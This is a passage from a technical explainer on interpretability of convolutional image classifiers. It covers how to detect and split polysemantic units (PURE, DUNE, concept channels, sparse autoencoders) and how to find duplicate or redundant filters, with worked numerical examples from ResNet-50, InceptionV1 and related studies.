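Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), who developed the *PURE* method for splitting mixed units, used a similar calculation to see how common these units are. For each of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated the unit most strongly, cropped them, and divided the crops' CLIP embeddings into two groups. Then they subtracted the average distance within groups from the average distance between them. The difference was especially large for a few hundred units. One mixed unit responded to both printed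 letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

The true number of mixed units could be higher. Of five randomly picked units, three appeared to be mixed, a much larger share than a few hundred out of 2,048. Five units are too few for an estimate, but the discrepancy suggests that the count depends heavily on the cutoff for calling a unit mixed. Dividing the examples into two groups can also miss more complicated mixtures. Unit 1177 seemed to respond to three patterns, and using two groups hardly reduced the distances between its examples.

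### Comparing routes through the preceding layer

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own weights and activations instead of a second model. The method assumes that similar concepts reach a unit through similar channels in the previous layer. A unit that detects dog faces should receive input from much the same channels for a poodle as for a terrier, whereas a unit that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers should receive input from different channels for each.

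The method relies on attribution, which estimates how much an earlier channel contributed to a later value. Hesse and colleagues multiply each activation in the earlier channel by the gradient, the rate at which the later value changes with that activation, and add up the products over all positions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the classes that each unit matters for. A unit is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total attribution to the class score in more than 75% of the class's training images. With 2,048 units, the average share is 0.05%, so 3% is about 60 times the average.
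2. For a unit that is relevant to two classes, calculate how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to the unit's activation, averaged over all training images of one class. The result is a list of numbers called the average relevance vector. Do the same for the other class.
3. Calculate the cosine of the two vectors, and flag the unit as polysemantic if the cosine is below 0.5.

Step 1 alone would flag too many units, because related classes often share a detector. For example, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in the language model GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. For film reviews divided into two classes, the overlap exceeded 60%, but some of the shared neurons may just respond to features that all film reviews have in common.

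For a small example of steps 2 and 3, suppose that the preceding layer has three channels. Their average contributions to a unit are 6, 3 and 2 for clocks, and 0, 3 and 4 for cauliflowers. The cosine is

(6 × 0 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (7 × 5) = 17 / 35 = 0.49

where 7 and 5 are the lengths of the two vectors. The unit is just below the cut-off and counts as mixed. The first channel contributes only for clocks, while the other two contribute for both classes. If all the contributions for cauliflowers were twice as large, the cosine would stay the same, so the test compares routes and ignores how strongly the unit responds.

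Hesse and colleagues found that channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 is relevant to the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and that its two average relevance vectors have a cosine of 0.47. The image patches that activate it most strongly include both objects, and an image synthesised to activate it contains clock parts and cauliflower patterns. When they split the channel in two, one part responded mainly to clock images and the other mainly to cauliflower images, which supports the diagnosis that the original channel responds to unrelated patterns.

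Hesse and colleagues chose all three thresholds by hand, so the thresholds are less certain than the example. A cut-off of 0.45 instead of 0.5 would not have flagged channel 1660. To justify 0.5, they compared the cosines with the distance between class names in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Nearly all class pairs with a cosine below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet. But classes with distant meanings can still look alike. In the SemanticLens study, ResNet-50 used a mop-like concept for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog with a white, mop-like coat. The two classes would be far apart in WordNet, although a unit for this concept would detect a single visual pattern.

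### Errors in detection

Abstract concepts often cause false alarms in methods that rely on embeddings. Unit 271 of ResNet-50 appears to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs into separate groups, so the unit looked as if it responded to unrelated patterns. The PURE study found similar problems with a unit that seems to detect lines radiating from a point, because CLIP grouped the examples by the objects in them. Comparing contributions from the preceding layer can help, since two kinds of triangle may activate the same earlier channels even if CLIP represents the objects differently.

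Relevance in the preceding layer can also be misleading, because one concept may reach a unit through different channels. A wheel detector might receive input from one channel for wheels seen from the side and from another for wheels seen at an angle. If one class contains mostly side views and the other mostly angled views, their average relevance vectors could have a cosine near 0, although the unit detects only wheels. Conversely, if a channel in the preceding layer already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, both can reach the next unit through that channel, and the cosine will be high even though the unit responds to unrelated patterns.

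Near-identical images cause a related problem. When Dreyer and colleagues clustered examples by their contributions from the preceding layer, images of lacewings, a kind of insect, distorted the groups for unit 614, and images of buckeyes did the same for unit 1055. The resulting groups did not match the visual differences that CLIP found. If most of one group comes from a single class, the analysis is worth repeating with only a few images from that class.

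Because Hesse and colleagues' test compares classes, it cannot find a mixture within one class. It also misses a concept that appears in only a few of a class's images, such as a watermark on 10% of them, because the unit must be relevant in more than 75% of them. Hesse and colleagues expect their method to work better in later layers, where units are more closely related to the classes. Bağcı and colleagues' DUNE, another splitting method, needs no class labels because it clusters the contributions at the individual positions where a unit is most active. It also determines the number of groups from the data, so it does not force three concepts into two groups.

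Some units' responses to a second, unrelated pattern are visible only at lower activations. Suppose a unit has activations of about 10 for clocks and 4 for cauliflowers. Because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, the 30 images that activate the unit most strongly could all be clocks, and any score based on them would not reflect its response to cauliflowers. To detect such cases, one can take more examples or calculate the polysemanticity score separately for images from several parts of the activation range.

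A unit's weak response to a second pattern may serve no function, however. In the pentagon, each feature slightly activates its neighbours' signals, and the network filters out this interference. Similarly, a unit's weak response to cauliflowers may have no effect on later layers. Finding out whether it does requires a causal test on cauliflower images, such as ablating the unit.

Coherent groups of examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a language model in which the strongest examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. It is therefore useful to also calculate the polysemanticity score for random combinations of units as a control. If the examples for most random combinations form two neat groups, as a unit's examples do, the groups are little evidence about that unit.

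### Defect or efficient code

Most people agree that mixed units are harder to interpret, but they disagree about whether mixing makes the network itself better or worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mixing may be desirable because it lets a model represent more concepts with limited computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later review, calls the question unsettled. It cites one study in which reducing the number of single-meaning neurons improved performance, and another that found a positive correlation between single-meaning neurons and a model's capacity.

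Another argument for mixing comes from neuroscience, where it is known as mixed selectivity. Suppose a network has to detect when exactly one of two features is present. If unit a responds to the first feature and unit b to the second, no weighted sum of a and b can separate these cases from the rest with a single threshold. Adding a unit m that responds only when both features are present solves the problem, since a + b − 2m is 1 for exactly one feature and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues report that measurements of neurons in the prefrontal cortex support this kind of benefit. They also describe models in which mixing makes it harder to recover the individual stimuli. The argument is less relevant to channel 1660, since combining clocks with cauliflowers is unlikely to help with any ImageNet class.

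The most direct evidence that mixing unrelated patterns lowers accuracy comes from Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They gave a small network eight groups of four inputs and trained it to detect whether all four inputs in any group were on. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. They then split each neuron in two, divided its connections between the halves, and continued training with the same number of non-zero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each group together, and to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random. Widening networks this way also improved accuracy in image classification, including in convolutional networks, and the gains were largest where many features had to share few neurons.

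These results are consistent with the efficiency argument. With a fixed number of units, mixing may be the best way to store many concepts, but a network with more units and the same number of weights can do better. Kong and colleagues changed both the connection pattern and the number of neurons, so reduced mixing may not explain the whole improvement. Efficiency also depends on which resource is scarce. As Shi and colleagues explain, a narrow layer uses fewer activations but may still need many weights to read the concepts back. Reading 20,000 features from 2,048 units, with a separate weighted sum for each, takes about 41 million weights.

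Superposition may also make networks easier to attack, because a small change to the input can activate many overlapping features at once. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment with synthetic data in which all 1,000 attacks failed once the network had as many dimensions as classes. Evidence from trained networks is less consistent. One study found that the activations of more robust ResNet-18 models were easier to reconstruct from a small number of learned features, which may indicate less superposition, but another found that the effective number of features can rise as robustness improves. The two studies used different indirect measures, so they do not establish how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers.

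If a shortage of units were the main cause of mixing, wider networks should have fewer mixed units. The SemanticLens study found more mixing in ResNet-18, which has 512 units in its last layer, than in wider ResNets. But the PURE study, using a different measure, found signs of less mixing in ResNet-34 (also 512 units) than in ResNet-101 (2,048 units). PURE's analysis was not designed to compare architectures, so the relationship between width and mixing remains uncertain.

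More capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested how well 377 participants understood features from six vision transformers. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features meant to have one meaning each. Participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image, with chance performance scoring 50. A standard supervised model scored 86, while the newer DINOv2 and SigLIP scored about 71. The scores had no significant correlation with ImageNet accuracy, although a sample of six models can reveal only a strong relationship. Since the sparse autoencoders had already removed much of the mixing, mixed units cannot be the only reason that capable models are hard to interpret.

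Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier test, in which people choose which of two images activates a unit. They replaced the informative examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, partly because they could rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, with 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 exceeded its new baseline by more, about 27 points against 23.

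Average scores can also hide which units respond to unrelated patterns. Colin and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that differences in interpretability between models came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. The study linked these units to superposition. Ranking a layer's units by polysemanticity score and inspecting the highest ones is therefore more informative than comparing the layer's average with another model's.

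## Splitting a mixed unit into separate ones

If a unit mixes clocks with cauliflowers, two units should be able to replace it, one that responds to clocks and one that responds to cauliflowers, with activations that add up to the original unit's activation on every image. Trying to build these two units therefore tests whether the original unit is mixed.

Checking that the parts add up to the original unit is the weaker test, because any division of the unit's incoming weights would pass, including a random one. Better evidence is how differently the parts respond, preferably on images that were not used to make the split. A clean split does not prove that the patterns are unrelated, because the wheel detector described earlier would also split cleanly into its separate routes for side views and angled views. Someone still has to look at the images that activate each part.

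To compare the methods, suppose a unit has a clock input with a weight of 2, a cauliflower input with a weight of 3, and a shared input with a weight of 1 that is active for both clocks and cauliflowers.

| Image | Input activations | Contributions (weight × activation) | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 4, 0, 1 | 8, 0, 1 | 9 |
| Cauliflower | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 9, 1 | 10 |

The unit's activation is almost the same for both images, but the contributions have little in common.

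### Grouping images by their route

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, assumes that each pattern reaches a mixed unit by its own route. It has three steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate unit k most strongly.
2. For each image, calculate the contribution of every unit i in the preceding layer, again as activation times gradient: Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ.
3. Sort the images into groups with similar contributions, using k-means clustering, which places each image in the group with the closest average. Each group represents one "virtual" unit.

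In the example, the gradient is the weight, so step 2 gives the contributions in the table. A new image with inputs of 3, 0 and 2 has contributions of 6, 0 and 2. Their distance is 2.2 from the clock contributions and 10.9 from the cauliflower contributions, so PURE assigns the image to the clock unit. However, PURE can assign each image to only one group. A picture of a clock next to a cauliflower, with inputs of 4, 3 and 1, has contributions of 8, 9 and 1. PURE would assign it to the cauliflower unit, although the clock accounts for nearly half of the activation.

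Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the last layer before the classifier in ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers. They judged the groups by the CLIP distances described earlier, which should be small within a group and large between groups. For comparison, they grouped the images by the activations of the whole layer, as O'Mahony and colleagues had proposed in 2023, and by embeddings from DINOv2, a vision transformer that served as an approximate upper limit. PURE separated the images nearly as well as DINOv2 did. It did better than activations in all three networks, with any number of groups from two to five.

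Grouping images by their activations works less well because activations reflect everything in the picture. One unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations also varied with the airplanes and boats in the same images. In ResNet-50, many of the images that most strongly activated unit 385 showed shoji, Japanese paper screens. Grouping by activations put the shoji images in one group and all the others in a second.

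K-means always produces the number of groups requested, so getting two groups is not evidence that a unit is mixed. PURE split one ResNet-50 unit into one for lipsticks and one for boars, which are clearly unrelated. It split another into one for white spots on dark round objects and one for white spots on birds' wings, which could be a single pattern. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of groups, the distances between groups often shrank, and they take this as a sign that most units respond to one pattern.

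PURE leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy. But a virtual unit has no weights of its own, so nobody can switch it off or synthesise an image for it.

### Two concept channels and a residual

Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer just before the one that contains the mixed unit, copy all the other units into it, and replace the mixed unit with three channels. Two represent the concepts, and the third is a residual that corrects the sum.

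All three channels start with the mixed unit's weights. The method then compares the average relevance vectors of the two classes, meaning each input's average contribution for that class. It removes an input from the clock channel if

ρ × (contribution for cauliflowers) > (contribution for clocks)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, the input must contribute more than twice as much for cauliflowers as for clocks. The same rule with the classes exchanged gives the cauliflower channel. The residual keeps only the inputs that neither rule removes.

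In the example, the clock channel has weights of (2, 0, 1), the cauliflower channel (0, 3, 1) and the residual (0, 0, 1). Adding the two concept channels would count the shared input twice, so the network subtracts the residual:

(2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (2, 3, 1)

For the clock image, the three channels have activations of 9, 1 and 1, and 9 + 1 − 1 = 9. For the cauliflower image, the activations are 1, 10 and 1, and 1 + 10 − 1 = 10. Because the weights match, the result is correct for any image, including one that shows neither object.

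Hesse and colleagues applied the method to every unit that their test had flagged as mixed in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The table gives each new channel's average activation as a percentage of the original unit's.

| Images | Channel for concept 1 | Channel for concept 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each channel responds to its own concept about as strongly as the original unit did and hardly responds to the other. A channel's response can be negative when its remaining inputs have negative weights. Negative responses offset some of the excess above 100% in the other channel, but the rows still add up to 105% and 104%, which the paper does not explain. The claim that the split is exact therefore rests on how the channels are constructed, not on these averages.

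Hesse and colleagues made the splits with training images and measured the separation on validation images, so the separation is real evidence. But they left out images where the unit supplied 3% or less of the layer's attribution to the class. They also had no control, such as a random division of the same weights, to show how much separation would arise without a mixture.

Splits can be incomplete. An image synthesised for the clock half of channel 1660 still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two halves share many inputs. The method also needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time, though Hesse and colleagues expect that applying it repeatedly would separate more than two.

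### Dividing the weights without labels

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, combine PURE's unlabelled grouping with real, editable parts. Their method, DUNE, which an earlier version of the paper calls ELUDe, works as follows:

1. Find the positions in the feature maps where the unit is most active, often several hundred thousand of them.
2. At each position, multiply each input's activation by its weight to get a contribution vector, and scale the vector to length 1 so that only the route matters.
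3. Group the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds some number K of dense regions and leaves ambiguous vectors out.
4. Average the vectors in each group to get one representative vector per group.
5. Divide each of the unit's weights among K new parts.

Step 5 depends on whether an input clearly belongs to some of the groups. A set of groups S wins the input if

ρ × (smallest contribution within S) > (largest contribution outside S)

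where the contributions are absolute values from the representative vectors. The parts in S then share the weight equally and the other parts get zero. If no set wins, all K parts share the weight equally.

In the example, the representative vectors are about (0.99, 0, 0.12) for clocks and (0, 0.99, 0.11) for cauliflowers. At ρ = 0.5, the clock group wins the clock input and the cauliflower group wins the cauliflower input. Neither wins the shared input, since half of 0.12 is less than 0.11, so DUNE divides its weight of 1 in two:

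(2, 0, 0.5) + (0, 3, 0.5) = (2, 3, 1)

The parts' activations are 8.5 and 0.5 for the clock image, which add up to exactly 9, and 0.5 and 9.5 for the cauliflower image, which add up to exactly 10. If the unit has a bias, DUNE divides it in proportion to each part's average share of the weights, which here is one half.

DUNE chooses ρ separately for each unit by trying 20 values and keeping the one that best separates the parts. If HDBSCAN finds only one group, DUNE treats the unit as not mixed and leaves it whole. This rarely happened in DINOv2. In one setting, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units in the last layer.

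However, the number of parts depends on the settings, so it is not a count of the unit's concepts. In that same layer, DUNE produced an average of about 4 parts per unit from 60,000 positions and 8 from 400,000. Allowing smaller groups raised the average to 11. A better test is whether the parts are more coherent than those of a random split. Bağcı and colleagues made this comparison on DINOv2 with a coherence score, which measures how similar the network's representations are at the points where a part is most active. The score was 36 for the original units, 36 for randomly divided ones and 65 for DUNE's parts, so having more units does not explain the improvement.

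DUNE works only on fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. In ResNet-50, it can split units in the last convolutional layer but not in the 3×3 layers or the first layer. It can also be slow. One run on a DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on a single A100 GPU, although the program was not optimised for speed.

### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional layers

The methods so far start from one unit, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches the whole layer for directions that each correspond to a single pattern. These directions can involve any combination of units, which makes the method suitable for superposition.

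In a convolutional layer, every position in the feature maps supplies one vector, with a number for each unit. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7×7 maps, so each image supplies 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers. The autoencoder approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the activation of the corresponding feature. There are more features than units, but only a few may be active at once. An expansion factor of 8 would give this layer 16,384 features.

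The traditional way to keep most features inactive is to add a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, to the squared error of the reconstruction, which makes some error inevitable. Suppose x consists of one feature of strength 1 whose direction has length 1. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, it reconstructs the feature at 0.9. The newer k-sparse autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, but it still loses whatever those k features cannot represent.

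Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers or blocks of InceptionV1, with expansion factors from 2 to 8. Earlier researchers had found units in this network that detect curves at different orientations, but some orientations were missing. Gorton found autoencoder features that detect curves at several of the missing orientations, so the network represents those curves even though no single unit does. An autoencoder also split a unit that responds to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

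Unit 359 in the mixed3b block responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and one for both together. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the view that the unit is a mixture, but it also shows that how the unit is split depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

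Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with the next five blocks, mixed4a to mixed4e. Sparse autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty often produce many features that never activate, much like dead filters. In a language-model autoencoder that Bozoukov cites, only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. To avoid this, Bozoukov used k-sparse autoencoders with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16, and used the same weights for encoding and decoding.

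Each block of InceptionV1 contains parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. Bozoukov found that features for animals and their parts rely heavily on the 5×5 branch in most of these blocks, while colour features in mixed4d rely on the 1×1 branch. But few features use only one branch. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its weight in the 5×5 branch. Autoencoders trained on one branch, including those in her main experiments, therefore miss mixtures that span branches.

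Some of Bozoukov's features respond only to animals on the left or right side of the picture. The padding tests described earlier could show whether such features rely on the image border, but he did not run them. Both researchers show selected examples but no systematic evaluation. They trained mostly on positions with strong activations, to save computation on backgrounds. An examiner who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds should include more background positions.

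Paulo and Belrose, cited by both Hesse and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues, found that training an autoencoder repeatedly on the same data can produce different features. To measure this, one can train the autoencoder several times from different random starting weights, pair the directions from two runs as closely as possible, and average their cosine similarities. A feature that appears in only one run is poor evidence that a unit is mixed. On DINOv2, DUNE was more stable than all the autoencoders, including the Archetypal type, which is designed for stability. There is no comparable test on a convolutional network.

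### DUNE compared with sparse autoencoders

Bağcı and colleagues did most of their comparisons on transformers, but they included one convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2 Base. They split a layer near its output and measured the results in five ways. Besides the coherence score, they had three vision-language models judge which of two units had the more coherent top images, and they tested how well one concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. They also measured ImageNet accuracy and how much of the layer's variation the parts reproduce:

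R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is an original activation, â its reconstruction and ā the average activation. An exact reconstruction scores 100%.

| ConvNeXt V2 Base | Coherence | Rank by model judges | Activation prediction | ImageNet accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 9.9 | 6 | 18.2 | 86.74% | 100% |
| DUNE | 32.7 | 4 | 18.5 | 86.74% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 30.4 | 2 | 33.0 | 86.69% | 84.0% |
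| BatchTopK autoencoder | 25.7 | 1 | 29.8 | 86.70% | 84.8% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 23.4 | 3 | 27.5 | 86.67% | 84.4% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 17.4 | 5 | 19.1 | 86.66% | 73.9% |

DUNE reproduces the layer exactly, but its parts are not clearly easier to interpret than the autoencoders' features. Its activation-prediction score is barely higher than that of the original units, and the model judges rated three of the four autoencoders higher. It leads only on coherence, the least convincing of the three measures. In a test on DINOv2, using the averages of clustered activations as directions scored 80 on coherence, well above DUNE's 65, but did worse on the other two.

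The autoencoders lose between 15% and 26% of the layer's variation, yet accuracy falls by at most 0.08 percentage points, or about 40 of the 50,000 validation images. Most of the lost variation evidently matters little for these labels, but what is lost could still include the flaw an examiner is looking for, such as a response to a rare watermark.

The results on DINOv2 are more favourable to DUNE, but they should not be used in place of results on a CNN. DUNE raised activation prediction from 10.5 to 34.1 and kept the original accuracy of 84.3%, while the four strongest autoencoders lowered it to between 81% and 83%. When models judged the parts, DUNE's won 67% of their comparisons with those of other methods, more than any autoencoder's. The parts from semi-NMF, a simpler method that also describes the layer with a set of directions, won 78%. With about half as many parts per unit, DUNE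 scored below all four autoencoders on activation prediction.

The advantage of real parts is that one can edit them. Bağcı and colleagues split units in the vision transformer of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, and set to zero all the parts that supported a chosen object. The object disappeared from 69% of the captions, compared with 19% when they zeroed the original units instead. The edits were not very precise, because only 56% of the other objects remained in the captions, compared with 78% for the original units.

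| Method | Class labels needed | Reproduces the original exactly | Parts can be edited | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | No | Yes, because it does not change the network | No | Assigns each image to a single group |
| Concept channels and residual (Hesse and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two concepts at a time |
| DUNE | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes | Only fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions |
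| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | Yes, but the edited layer is an approximation | Features can change between training runs |

For a single suspicious unit, PURE is a sensible start because it needs only 100 images and no change to the network. If the groups it finds look unrelated, splitting the unit into real parts lets one test each pattern's effect separately. An autoencoder is more useful when the pattern seems to involve many units, provided the relevant features reappear in a second training run.

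Splitting can also create duplicate units. DUNE treats each unit independently, so if several units in a layer respond partly to dogs, each may produce its own unit for dogs. Bağcı and colleagues suggest using the correlation between units' activations to find and remove these duplicates.

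## Finding filters and units that duplicate each other

A layer can contain several dog detectors even if nobody has split its units. Whether two of them count as duplicates depends on the test. Two filters may have similar weights, correlated activations, or concept examples that appear to show the same thing, and none of these similarities guarantees the others.

### Three tests that can disagree

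A 1×1 filter with two input channels has only two weights. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but their outputs are identical if the two input channels always carry the same map. The filters (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but their outputs have a correlation of −1 if the first input is always 1 and the second varies between 0 and 2. As the second input rises from 0 to 2, the first filter's output rises from 3 to 5 and the second's falls from 3 to 1.

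Units with similar meanings don't always activate together. In the earlier example of zebra and boarfish stripes from Dreyer and colleagues, two units may have nearly the same semantic embedding, but their activations would hardly correlate because one activates on zebras and the other on fish. Conversely, units for trains and railway tracks can have correlated activations because trains and tracks appear in the same photographs, even though they look nothing alike once the examples are cropped.

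A unit that others can replace may still be important. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) grouped the channels of a small ConvNeXt twice, once by local measures of replaceability and once by their relation to the image's class. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.11, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they agree only by chance. This was a pilot with three training runs on 100 ImageNet classes, and the two properties were more closely linked in the ConvNeXt than in the older CNNs.

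### Grouping filters by their weights

Comparing weights requires no images. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Building Efficient ConvNets Using Redundant Feature Pruning*, use agglomerative clustering, which builds groups from the bottom up:

1. Flatten each filter, with all its kernels, into one vector, and treat each vector as a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups whose members have the highest average cosine similarity, and merge them if that average exceeds a threshold τ.
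3. Repeat until no two groups exceed τ.
4. Keep one randomly chosen filter from each group. Delete the others, their feature maps, and the weights in the next layer that read those maps.
5. Retrain the smaller network.

Suppose three filters have similarities of 0.9 (A and B), 0.6 (B and C) and 0.4 (A and C), and the merging threshold τ is 0.54. A and B merge. C stays separate because its average similarity to the pair is 0.5, even though its similarity to B alone exceeds τ. Cosine similarity ignores scale, which suits ReLU networks because the next layer can compensate for differences in scale. A filter and its negative have a cosine of −1 and rightly count as different, since the ReLU keeps one filter's response where it zeroes the other's.

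Ayinde and Zurada tested the method on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. As a control, they deleted the same number of filters at random. They also compared it with an earlier method that deletes the filters with the smallest weights. That earlier method removed somewhat fewer parameters.

| Network | Parameters removed by clustering | Error before pruning | Error after clustering | Error after random deletion | Error after deleting small filters |
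|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.1% | 6.20% | 6.33% | 6.70% | 6.60% |
| ResNet-56 | 23.7% | 6.61% | 6.88% | 6.94% | 6.94% |
| ResNet-110 | 34.2% | 6.35% | 6.73% | 7.41% | 6.70% |

VGG-16 made only 13 more mistakes on 10,000 test images after losing 78% of its parameters. Random deletion added only 50 mistakes, so most of the recovery must come from retraining rather than from choosing the right filters. In ResNet-56, choosing filters and deleting them at random differed by six mistakes. A survey by Vadera and Ameen (2021), *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, describes similar results from Liu and colleagues. After whole channels were pruned, networks of the reduced shape did as well when trained from random weights as when the surviving weights were fine-tuned. Good accuracy after pruning and retraining therefore shows that a narrower network is enough for the task, but it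 is weak evidence that the deleted filters were duplicates. Measuring accuracy before retraining would be a better test.

The threshold is another reason for doubt. Ayinde and Zurada tried values of τ from 0.1 to 1 on VGG-16 and chose 0.54 because it gave the lowest test error, which makes the result slightly optimistic. Two filters with a cosine of 0.54 are related, but few people would call them copies. They are 57° apart, and scaling one to fit the other as closely as possible still leaves 71% of the other's squared weights unexplained.

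A fixed similarity threshold is also easier to exceed by chance in layers whose filters have fewer weights. A first-layer filter in VGG-16 has 27 weights, and among 64 such filters with random weights, about three of the 2,016 pairs would exceed a similarity of 0.54. A 3×3 filter with 128 input channels has 1,152 weights, and a pair of random filters that size would practically never exceed it.

RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017), in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, used stricter thresholds of 0.8 and above and found far fewer duplicates in convolutional layers. They linked every pair of filters whose similarity exceeded the threshold and treated each connected set as one group. This rule is looser than average similarity, since A, B and C in the example above would all join through B. Even so, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer of a small CNN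 trained on CIFAR-10 and absent from its later layers. They were plentiful in fully connected networks. At a threshold of 0.9, a first layer of 100 units formed 91 groups, while one of 1,000 units formed only 356. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that CNNs rarely develop identical filters because they have fewer parameters and overfit less.

The two studies are compatible, since VGG-16 is much larger than the small CNN and a threshold of 0.54 includes many pairs that 0.8 does not. A cosine above 0.9 is a reasonable sign of duplicate filters, while a value around 0.5 is a reason to look at the activations.

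RoyChowdhury and colleagues also show how to remove a true duplicate without changing the output. Suppose one filter has weights w and another has 2w, neither has a bias, and a unit in the next layer reads them with weights of 3 and 1. Because the ReLU, written φ, preserves positive scaling,

3φ(w · x) + 1φ(2w · x) = 5φ(w · x)

A single filter w with an outgoing weight of 5 therefore replaces both. Deleting the second filter would leave 3φ(w · x), which is 40% too low. In the fully connected networks, merging groups this way lowered accuracy less than deleting the filters with the smallest weights. In the CNN, strict thresholds left almost nothing to merge and loose ones merged filters that were too different, so deleting filters with small weights worked as well or better.

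Singh, Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Filter Correlations for Deep Model Compression*, find the most strongly correlated pairs of filters, then train the network further to make the two filters in each pair as alike as possible before removing one of them. The extra training is useful because correlated filters may still carry some separate information.

A layer's depth does not reliably predict whether it will contain duplicates. In VGG-16, clustering removed almost no filters from layers 5 to 7 but kept only 59 of the 512 in layer 11. In the two ResNets, the earliest stage had the most similar filters. Depthwise layers need different treatment because their kernels normally repeat a few patterns, according to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*. Two identical depthwise kernels are also applied to different channels, so their outputs can be entirely different.

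### Prunable and redundant units

Some duplication can be found from activations but not from weights, including units that repeat a combination of several others. Suppose units a and b vary independently by the same amount, and unit c is always a + b. The correlation of c with either one is only 0.71, so no pair looks like a duplicate, but c adds no information to a and b.

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit redundant if its activations are a linear combination of those of other units in its layer. They call a set of units prunable if deleting it hardly changes the network's outputs. They prove with constructed examples that neither property implies the other. Take a narrow network with one unit u whose outgoing weight is 2, so its output is 2u, and widen it to two units in three ways:

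| Units | Outgoing weights | Output | Redundant unit? | Prunable unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, u | 2, 0 | 2u | Yes | Yes, the second |
| u, v (unrelated to u) | 2, 0 | 2u | No | Yes, the second |
| u, u | 51, −49 | 2u | Yes | No |

All three rows have the same output. In the last row, deleting either unit changes the output to −49u or 51u, so both would look indispensable in an ablation test even though they are exact copies. Merging them and adding their outgoing weights would remove one unit without changing the output.

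To measure redundancy, Casper and colleagues record each unit's activations at up to 50,000 sampled positions across the test images, then use principal component analysis to find how many components explain 95% of the variance. If a layer of 512 units needs 200 components, 312 units count as redundant. Units that detect rare features can be wrongly counted as redundant because they have little variance. For example, a watermark detector that activates at a strength of 1 on 0.1% of positions, and at 0 elsewhere, has a variance of about 0.001. Dead units have no variance and also count as redundant, so an examiner should remove them first.

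To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues delete random units in increasing numbers until 20% of the predicted labels change. This is a generous tolerance, equivalent to 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In convolutional layers, they treat every position in every feature map as a separate unit. Deleting scattered positions leaves their neighbours in the same map intact, and these often carry similar information, so the results may overstate how many whole filters the network could lose.

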